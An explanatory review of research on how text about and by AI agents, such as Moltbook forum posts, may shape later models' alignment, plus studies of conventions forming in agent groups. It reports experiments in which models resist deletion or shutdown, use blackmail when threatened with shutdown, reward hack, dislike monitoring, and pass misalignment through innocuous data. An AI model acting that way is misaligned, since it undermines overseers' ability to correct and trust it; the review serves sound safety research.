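A model is aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it does not, for example because it deceives them or avoids being shut down. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models become more or less aligned after training on text about AI systems. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. The training texts differed mainly in what they contained about AI:

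- ordinary web text
- the same text without most discussion of AI or of menacing non-human minds, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining text (repeats of other documents filled the gap)
- ordinary web text plus about 1% of documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action
- ordinary web text plus about 1% of documents in which an AI chooses an aligned action

Language models wrote the added documents in the style of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. The experiment therefore tests model-written text directly, but it doesn't test forum posts.

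To measure misalignment, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on books, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, a model designing its own successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight prompt formats that include both orders of the two options.

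The added documents covered situations from 2,671 of these questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Text about AI in the training data | Score on questions with matching documents | Score on textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
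| Ordinary amount plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The accounts of good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to questions the documents did not cover. The accounts of bad behaviour added only six points on questions the documents covered and nothing on the others. Removing text about AI lowered both scores, which suggests that what people already write about AI makes models somewhat less aligned, although removing nearly a tenth of a corpus also changes other things.

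Choosing at random would give a score of 50%, so the model with ordinary text, at 45%, had little overall preference for the aligned option. This score doesn't mean that it would misbehave in nearly half of real situations. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and their error bars reflect only differences between prompts. A gap of six points could therefore be an accident of one training run, though a gap of 36 is unlikely to be.

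### What remains after post-training

After pretraining, developers post-train a model on example conversations and on judgments of which answers are better. This could erase what the model learned about AI from the web.

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with extra accounts of good behaviour scored 9%, compared with 34% for the one with ordinary text. The model with extra accounts of bad behaviour also scored below 34%, possibly because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. However, accounts of bad behaviour left a lasting increase in misalignment under some of the later insertion schedules.

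The timing of the good accounts mattered less. Post-trained models scored 13.2% when the accounts were present throughout pretraining and 15.2% when the team added them only in the last 1% of training, which required about a tenth as much synthetic text. The good accounts lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

The evidence from a more capable model is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used a model similar in size to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good accounts, another on the same amount of bad accounts, and a third on neither. All three then had post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

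- On the two-option questions, the models came out in the expected order, but with smaller gaps.
- In conversations, the models trained on good and bad accounts scored about the same on most tests. Both did at least as well as the third model.
- On tasks that involved acting, such as impossible coding problems that tempt a model to cheat, average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI misbehaviour may make the subject more salient to a model, and that this could make good behaviour easier to learn later. If so, the moral of the stories matters less than the results on the two-option questions suggest. The experiment used far less synthetic text than the main version of the original experiment, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from more text. But Tice and colleagues obtained strong effects from 500 million tokens late in training, so the smaller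 amount of text probably doesn't fully explain the result.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues described a stranger effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
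3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the owl-loving teacher model named owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Cloud and colleagues also found that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through numbers, even after they removed those with negative associations.

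Forum posts are prose, so Gisler and colleagues' experiment is a closer comparison. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. A student model trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher model. The effect was still 18.1 points when every paraphrased sentence criticised dolphins. It was 11.1 points for eagles but less than four for owls, wolves and elephants, so some preferences are passed on much more readily than others.

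Skills can also pass from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions. Training a student model on those answers raised the student's letter-counting accuracy by 16.8 points. A filter for objectionable content would be unlikely to reject such text.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights (a model's internal numbers). Learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights by a small vector t. Let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on number sequences respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's number outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

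s = ηJᵀJt

where η is the step size. The student's change then satisfies

s · t = η|Jt|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change unless that change has no effect on the number outputs.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its preference for owls is b, and its output on numbers is a + b. If the teacher's b rises by 0.1, its number output also rises by 0.1. The simplest way for the student to match this is to raise both weights by 0.05. The student's preference for owls then rises half as much as the teacher's, although the student trained only on numbers. A different model whose number output is a − b would match the same rise by raising a by 0.05 and lowering b by 0.05, so its preference for owls would fall.

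*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first step near the shared starting point. The theorem does not guarantee that the student keeps moving toward the teacher over many steps.

A shared starting model helps a lot but isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small models that differed in their initial weights, training data or design. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to prefer the animal more strongly than any control student did, and their median gain was 35.3 points. When both the initial weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

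The training method also makes a large difference. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Nief and colleagues found no effect when they trained all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

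Calling the effect an artefact now seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues obtained it while training all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the effect depends on how tightly training constrains the student. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights in training. More distinct examples strengthened the effect, but full training needed orders of magnitude more.

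These results make subliminal learning from a forum most plausible when a company fine-tunes a model on posts by agents running on that same model. A model pretrained from scratch does not share starting weights with the agents whose posts it trains on, and its training data includes text from many different models, whose traits may conflict.

### What agents say about themselves

Moltbook has plenty of material for the more direct route. Li and colleagues classed about 31% of the content in their study of agent communities as reflection on consciousness and agents' identity. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) traces this largely to the identity files that agents receive, through which a few lines from a template can reappear in thousands of posts. OpenClaw's template for one of these files, SOUL.md, includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The files also tell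 agents that their memory does not last between sessions, and one agent wrote that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember".

Training on statements like these can change a model's stated preferences as well as its vocabulary. *Consciousness Cluster*, by Chua and colleagues, describes models that learned to claim they were conscious. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), these models also began to express sadness about shutdown, aversion to having their reasoning monitored, and a stronger preference for autonomy and lasting memory. None of these preferences appeared in the training text. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks, and the changes were smaller in two open models than in GPT-4.1.

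Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or the running process. The dialogues contained no claims of consciousness, wishes or value judgments. Models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights, and models that learned to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject ending it.

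Resistance fell in 14 of 20 comparisons where the proposed change affected something the model did not identify with, so the models had not become more resistant to change in general. Models that identified with their weights approved their own replacement 74% of the time if an identical copy would keep running elsewhere, compared with 47% for the original models. What a model learns to identify with can therefore make it easier or harder to replace.

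Both studies trained models to give consistent answers about themselves. A forum contains conflicting views from many agents, and these appear in pretraining data as things that others said. Forum posts could therefore have a much weaker effect on a model's view of itself.

### A model trained on Moltbook posts

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first study of how training on Moltbook text affects a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 posts from the forum's first 12 days, at three levels of training intensity. For comparison, they trained the same model on an equal number of Reddit posts.

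TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, measured truthfulness. For a separate set of questions, another model, DeepSeek-3.2, rated the alignment of the answers from 1 to 100.

| Training | Truthfulness, Moltbook | Truthfulness, Reddit | Alignment, Moltbook | Alignment, Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% | 90.6 | 92.5 |
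| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% | 92.5 | 86.9 |

Given the Reddit comparison, most of the fall from 36.6% to 18.7% looks like an effect of training on social media posts in general, rather than evidence that agents' writing is unusually harmful. Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline in alignment, but the Moltbook model with the most training scored almost the same as the original. The medium scores are very uncertain, with margins of about 15 points for Moltbook and 17 for Reddit.

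The study doesn't settle whether forum posts pass on the attitudes they express. It did not measure the model's views on shutdown, memory or its owner, the subjects on which Moltbook differs most from Reddit. It also covers only one model and a period with a lot of token spam.

### From a post to a disposition

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents post about their own nature | Archives of Moltbook | Shown |
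| The posts enter the training corpora of major models | The pages are public, but no large developer has confirmed using them | Inferred |
| Accounts of AI behaviour change a model's answers | Controlled pretraining, with about 1% of the text | Shown in small models |
| Agents' posts change a model more than people's posts do | One comparison with Reddit | Not shown |
| The change survives post-training and affects actions | Conflicting results from different models and methods | Unsettled |
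| Forum agents pass on traits that their posts don't mention | Laboratory experiments, mostly with a shared starting model | Inferred |

The small amount of text is a further difficulty. If posts and comments are about as long as those in Brach and colleagues' data, the eight-month Moltbook archive holds somewhat under 2 billion tokens. That is less than 0.02% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, or at most a fiftieth of the share that Tice and colleagues used. Much of it is spam, and it would compete with everything people have written about AI. But it is unclear whether a model's behaviour depends on the share of such text or the total amount. Tice and colleagues changed a small model's behaviour with only 500 million tokens, and they leave for future work whether a fixed amount is enough for larger models.

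A developer could also give forum text far more weight by using it late in training. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports that documents discussing whether Claude reward hacks, without showing how, could raise or lower how often the model did it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Posts in which agents swap stories about cheating on their tasks might have a similar effect, but nobody has tested this.

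### Accounts of good conduct

Agent-written text could also make later models better behaved. The best evidence from a production setting is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In one test, a model acting as an agent learns that a company plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about an employee. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The share of runs in which the model used blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

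This looks more hopeful than OpenAI's result, but the two experiments differ in important ways. Anthropic's documents describe the character the model will later play and explain why that character makes its choices. Anthropic's post-training also included work on harmlessness, which OpenAI deliberately left out. Blackmail was one of the few tests where OpenAI's model trained on good accounts did better than the one trained on bad accounts.

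Training conversations seem to reduce misalignment much more when they include the reasons for good behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which an AI only avoided a misaligned action, misalignment fell from 22% to 15%. Conversations that included more ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. If the same holds for forum text, a post in which an agent explains why it reported its own mistake to its owner would be more useful for training later models than one that only says it did.

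Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then relies more on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems generally behave. Owners often give their agents other names and personalities, so this learned behaviour may matter more for those agents than for an ordinary chatbot.

Good accounts also have limited effects. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that documents about a model's intended values can change what the model learns from the same later training. But in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), documents convinced a model that reward hacking was compatible with being aligned, and it still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to hack. Tice and colleagues also found that their good accounts did not prevent misalignment from spreading after training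 on narrowly harmful examples.

Developers who want these benefits can add their own documents to the training data instead of relying on a forum. Kutasov and colleagues' collection of about 12,000 stories came to only 30 million tokens. Agents' accounts of good conduct would matter more to developers who train on web text without adding such documents.

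## How groups of agents form shared conventions that nobody set

A convention is an arbitrary choice that a group comes to share because each member gains by matching the others. Driving on the right is an example, since the left would work just as well if everyone used it. In simple games played in pairs, agents often settle on conventions without a leader or any instruction to agree as a group. They do so less reliably when they write freely instead of choosing from a short list.

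Agents can also act alike without having formed a convention. Copies of one model often answer a question the same way because they share the same training, as with the dark-matter explanations for the vanishing stars. If agents agree before any contact, the shared model is enough to explain it. If they disagree at first, and repeated runs end in agreement on different options, their interactions must have mattered. Interaction may still have mattered if the same option wins every time, because a group that starts out evenly divided can reliably settle on the same option.

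### The naming game

The best-known experiment is by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. A group of 24 agents, all running on the same model, plays a naming game:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its own last five games.
3. Each agent picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
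4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both agents' records and picks a new pair.

The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2". It does not mention a group or say that partners change, so the agents have no reason to aim for agreement across the group.

Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still settled on a single letter by about round 15, with each agent playing once or twice per round on average. Groups running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached consensus in a similar number of rounds.

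The experiment includes both kinds of sameness. When agents could use the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A on their first move and the groups then converged on it, which mostly reflects the shared model. When the agents chose from ten letters that didn't include A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no detectable preference on the first move, and its groups agreed on different letters in different runs.

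### The first three rounds with two names

Ashery and colleagues also ran the game with only two names, Q and M, which makes it possible to follow how a preference develops. In 10,000 trials, Llama 3.1 agents chose M on their first move 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

In the second round, agents repeated their choice 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. The chance of choosing M, averaged over the four possible histories, was 48.7%, still close to even.

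This rule cannot produce consensus on its own. If one agent plays Q, the other plays M, and they then swap names, the group has as many supporters of each name as before. Agreement has to come from how agents use a longer record.

By the third round, the two names no longer get equal treatment. The table shows the chance of choosing M for the eight most likely histories:

| First two games | Last partner chose M | Last partner chose Q | Average |
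| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success, then success | 99.9% | 1.1% | 50.5% |
| Failure, then success | 100.0% | 0.4% | 50.2% |
| Success, then failure | 93.6% | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| Failure, then failure | 84.8% | 54.9% | 69.9% |
| All eight histories | | | 56.3% |

If the model treated the names alike, every average would be 50%. Nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50% comes from agents that have failed twice. These agents have seen each name once, and they lean toward M even when their last partner chose Q. As M becomes more common, agents that choose it succeed more often and keep it. All 40 runs with Llama 3.1 settled on M.

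Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appears in groups whose members show no preference on their first move. Groups also settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3 and in 36 of 40 with Llama 2. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet they did so in 26 of 40, which is weak evidence of bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. A version of Llama 3.1 without the usual assistant training also developed a preference when tested with a different pair of names, so assistant training is not the only cause.

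*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) describes a related experiment that helps show how agents use longer records. It compared the choices of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash with two simple rules. The first rule picks the option that recent partners chose most often, and the second picks the option that has earned the agent the most points. The first rule matched the agents' choices better. An agent whose partners chose M in four of its last five games will therefore tend to stay with M after one failure, which breaks the swapping and favours whichever name is ahead.

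### Larger groups are more predictable

The individual agents are unbiased only in their first move. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely a single model was to make each choice after every possible record of five games, then used those probabilities to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched groups of live models. Testing one agent can therefore reveal a collective bias, but only if the test covers many different histories instead of asking for a single choice.

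Researchers tested eleven pairs of words that often reveal social bias, such as "her" and "his", on four models. Interaction between agents could strengthen an initial preference, create one or reverse it. For example, Llama 3.1 agents at first preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more came to favour "gay". All four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but QwQ-32B and Phi-4 groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups converged on "his".

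Chance matters less as a group grows. A few early matches can decide which word wins in a small group, but in larger groups such accidents average out and the model's tendencies prevail. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large groups of Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on two of the pairs, "old" or "young" and "less" or "more".

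### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer correctly predicted that the game would converge on one choice. Convergence might therefore reproduce published findings rather than reveal something new about groups of agents.

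Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that each model acted on the assumption that it had a single partner. Sticking to the first successful name makes sense with one partner, but in a group it would leave different pairs using different names. Recall also doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 groups that start in full agreement on Q switch to M without any outside push.

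The reply seems right about which name becomes the convention and why agreement sometimes breaks down. The objection still matters for using agents as stand-ins for people, but it matters less for predicting what agents will do, because agents on the open web run on models trained on the same literature.

### How many agents it takes to change a convention

A committed minority is a group of members who always push one option, whatever the others do. Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on one of two names, M or Q, and added agents that always used the other. M is the "strong" name, which groups tend to choose on their own, and Q is the "weak" one. The table gives the smallest number of added agents that overturned the convention.

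| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Sixteen of 24 agents is a majority. The Llama 3 figures are not fully comparable with the rest, because those agents remembered only three games and the researchers ran that test three times instead of ten. An experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

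A simple calculation shows why a threshold exists at all. Suppose each ordinary agent plays whichever name it met more often in its last five games. Let p be the committed share, x the share of all agents playing the new name, and f(x) the chance that at least three of five random partners played it. After each agent has replaced its five memories,

new x = p + (1 − p) × f(x)

If 10% of agents are committed to a name, few ordinary agents meet three of them in five games, and the share of all agents using that name settles at about 11%. If 20% are committed, the share rises from 20% to 25%, then to 28%. It passes half after eight updates and eventually reaches 100%. The tipping point is about 16.5% committed agents. Real models do not follow this three-in-five rule exactly, and their preference for one name moves the tipping point up or down.

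*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes one example at the human threshold, a single run in which six committed agents in a group of 24 completely replaced a convention after 162 interactions. The run was chosen as an illustration because it converged.

### Who interacts with whom

In the original game, any agent can meet any other, but on most platforms agents meet only some of the others, which can stop a single convention from taking over.

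Mehdizadeh and Hilbert arranged 16 agents in networks where each agent played with only three neighbours. Agents usually came to match their neighbours, but several conventions often survived in different parts of the network. More conventions survived when agents remembered more games and when networks were clustered, meaning that an agent's neighbours also tended to be each other's neighbours. With a memory of ten games, clustered networks settled faster, after 190 pairings on average compared with 615 for the others, but into more separate conventions. Agents that linked different clusters did worst, because they kept meeting partners with conflicting conventions.

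In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated much larger networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured. Agreement took up to twelve times as long when each agent had only four neighbours. The network changed which word won in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, both with GPT-4o.

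The position of a committed minority mattered much more. In the network with the most unequal numbers of links, the median share needed to overturn a convention was:

- 3% when the committed agents had the most links
- 16% when they were in random positions
- 35% when they had the fewest links

Results varied widely around these medians. Some Llama conventions collapsed with no committed agents, while a few survived until every agent was committed. When the committed minority was placed at random, GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups were easier to tip in sparse networks than in groups where everyone could meet, but Llama's strong conventions were harder to tip.

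### The majority force

Agents on a forum may see what many others think at once, a case that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) studied in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Each agent holds one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" or "z". At each step, a randomly chosen agent sees a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses which opinion to support. Agents earn no points and have no memory.

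Let m be the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the group size. It is 1 if everyone holds the first opinion, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone holds the second. The chance that an agent chooses the first opinion is roughly

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. In a group of 50 split 30 to 20, m is 0.2. An agent then has a 50% chance of joining the majority if β is 0, 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3.

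A lasting majority can form only if β, which measures how strongly each agent follows the majority, is above 1. Below that, agents follow the majority too weakly to maintain it, and the group fluctuates around an even split.

Full agreement takes a stronger force, and the required strength grows with the group. When everyone agrees, m is 1, and the chance that an agent picks the other opinion anyway is 1 / (1 + e^(2β)), or about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters is therefore about N × e^(−2β). This is below one only if

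β > ½ ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the list of opinions gets longer. The force that agents exert gets weaker while the force that they need gets stronger, and the group size where the two are equal is the critical size. Beyond it, the time to reach full agreement grows exponentially.

De Marzo and colleagues estimate a critical size of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. Across models, the critical size grew roughly exponentially with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The less capable models could count the opinions about as well as the others, so misreading the list does not explain their smaller critical sizes.

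Ability alone cannot explain critical size, because GPT-4o came out after GPT-4 Turbo and had a much smaller one. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the trend is weak evidence of how large a group today's models could coordinate. The comparison with people is also loose, because it uses Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships someone can maintain, and nobody gave people the same task.

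The critical size also depends on the task. It is about 30 for Llama 3 70B in this test, but groups of 200 agents running on that model reached consensus in the naming game, where agents met one partner at a time and earned points for matching. A group that fails this test can also be close to full agreement. With β at 2, a group of 1,000 would fail even though about 98% of its members held the same opinion at any time, which would look like a convention on a forum.

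### Agents in groups of people

A September 2026 experiment, reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, suggests that agents can also change the conventions people form. Chen, Liu and colleagues put people and agents running on a Qwen model into groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired partners separately described the same abstract shape in one sentence. They then saw each other's sentences and earned more the closer the sentences were in meaning. People knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many agents were in the group.

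| Agents | People | Average similarity of final descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

The groups with three agents and those with 18 both reached fairly strong agreement, but on different kinds of description. Common words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the groups with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the groups with 18. In the groups with eight or more agents, people moved toward the agents' original wording more than the agents moved toward the people's.

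The agents had an advantage here because they shared a model. Their first descriptions were already much more alike than people's, and the agents changed their descriptions less over time. A person who met several agents would keep seeing similar wording, which can look like the group's norm. When the eight agents ran on a smaller, less consistent model, final similarity was 0.725 instead of 0.534.

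In a questionnaire, people in the groups with up to 12 agents were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. People in the group with 18 agents did not report this reluctance, but they agreed less with the final description. The finding for that group is based on six people.

The number of participants suggests that there was only one group for each condition. The statistical tests treat members of a group as independent, although they had influenced each other for 40 rounds. Another group of 21 people and three agents could easily have ended up less united than the all-human group. The finding of low agreement with eight agents is more reliable, because two further groups with the same mix but different instructions for the agents had the same result. The boundaries between the three patterns that Chen and colleagues describe are much less certain.

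### Hashtags that did not converge

In *Simulating hashtag dynamics with networked groups of generative agents*, Jha, Priniski and colleagues (2025) found much weaker coordination. Their agents read a short account of the Fukushima nuclear disaster and earned a point whenever they wrote the same hashtag as a neighbour. In an earlier experiment, groups of people given this task steadily came to share hashtags. Gemma and Qwen2 groups did too, but more slowly. Llama 3 groups showed little change, and the hashtags of DeepSeek-R1 groups became more varied.

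When agents were given an account of the 2022 Philippine presidential election, no model's agents coordinated well. Only 10% to 50% of them used the most common hashtag. Many hashtags named Bongbong Marcos, the first candidate in the prompt. This is another case of agents acting alike because of the prompt they were given rather than because they influenced each other.

Agreeing on a hashtag is harder than agreeing on a letter because there are countless options. Two agents can express the same idea and still fail to match, and Qwen2 made this more likely by joining several ideas into one long hashtag. The instructions also made agreement harder by adding "but don't always do so" to the permission to reuse a previous hashtag. An agent that followed this would sometimes abandon a successful choice, which agents in the naming game almost never did. The experiment is therefore good evidence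 that coordination depends on the setup, but weaker evidence that these models cannot coordinate.

### What the games can predict about open platforms

Agents in the naming game learn at once whether they matched, can always see their recent results, and lose points for a mismatch. On the forum Moltbook, few agents return to the discussions under their posts, many keep no record of how those posts did, and votes have had no clear effect on what they write next. Conventions of style or opinion will therefore probably form more slowly there than in the games, if they form at all.

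Conventions seem more likely where agents have to match each other to get something done. Two agents arranging a purchase need a common way to state a price and confirm an order. If Meta builds its network of Muse agents, such exchanges could be frequent, and a mismatch would have an immediate effect. But agents don't always create the formats they share. The token commands on Moltbook look alike because an outside website accepts only certain commands.

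Feeds could make up for some of the missing feedback. A ranked feed shows many agents the same popular posts, which is more like the list of opinions De Marzo and colleagues used than like random pairing. It also gives a few accounts far more exposure than the rest, and committed agents were most effective in well-connected positions. The analogy is imperfect because a well-connected agent in the naming game also plays more often, whereas the most visible authors on Moltbook mostly don't comment widely.

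Most of these experiments used copies of a single model, while agents on an open platform run on many. The choice of model may matter less when the options are arbitrary. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini 240 records of games in which their agents chose between arbitrary letters, and each model made the same choice as Gemini about 95% of the time. But with meaningful words, groups running on one model often preferred the opposite option from groups running on another. None of these studies tested what happens when models with opposite preferences share a group.

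The thresholds for committed minorities are the hardest results to apply, because measured thresholds run from zero to the entire group, depending on the model, the words and the network, and nobody has measured one on an open platform. If 16% were enough on Moltbook in a week with 12,400 active agents, someone could reach that share by adding about 2,400 accounts. That would have been easy in early 2026, when Wiz found no limit on the rate of sign-ups.

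## Telling unplanned coordination from hidden human direction

When many agents post similar things at about the same time, they may be influencing each other, or one owner may be running all the accounts. Several owners may also have given their agents the same prompt, or the agents may share a model or be reacting to the same post. Researchers usually can't see the prompts, the owners or what each agent read, so they have to infer the cause from the timing, the wording and the network of replies.

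### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Timing | Wording | Links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One owner with several accounts | Accounts start and stop together, sometimes seconds apart | Copies, or variations on one template | The same targets, with little real exchange among the accounts |
| Common prompt | A shared schedule that shifts when the prompt changes | Phrases from the prompt, starting with the first post | None needed |
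| Shared model | No particular pattern | Similar ideas and style, even before any contact | None needed |
| Same feed | A burst soon after a post becomes visible | The same subject, in different words | Many links to one post, few among those who reply |
| Interaction | Each step follows a chance to read the previous one | New details pass from one agent to another | Repeated contact, through replies or a shared page |

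A shared prompt can make agents look coordinated even if none of them has read the others' posts. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers had their own Moltbook agents follow the same file of seven steps. A scheduler started each agent every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions in a week. Agents set up this way go through the same routine at about the same times.

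A shared feed can also make independent agents appear coordinated. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) defines a coordination episode as at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within ten minutes, and reports 5,479 such episodes on posts in Moltbook's first 30 days. Independent agents could easily meet this definition. If agents reach a new post independently at an average rate of five per ten minutes, a given ten-minute window has a 56% chance of containing at least five.

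Posts with these episodes received about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts. That comparison is partly circular because the burst itself counts as engagement. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that their labels do not establish intent.

### Posting intervals and Moltbook's restart

The best-known attempt to separate human direction from agents' own activity is by Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*. OpenClaw agents visit Moltbook on a schedule, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. An owner who prompts it at odd moments would make the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

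coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 0.18. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of 1.3.

Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks and tried to classify the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. Li labeled 15.3% of them autonomous (a coefficient below 0.5) and 54.8% human-influenced (above 1), and left the other 29.9% undecided. About 82% of all agents had posted too rarely to classify.

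Li used an outage to check the method. Moltbook went offline after the security breach that Wiz discovered, and when it came back, every owner had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-influenced agents returned first and that the timing method therefore works.

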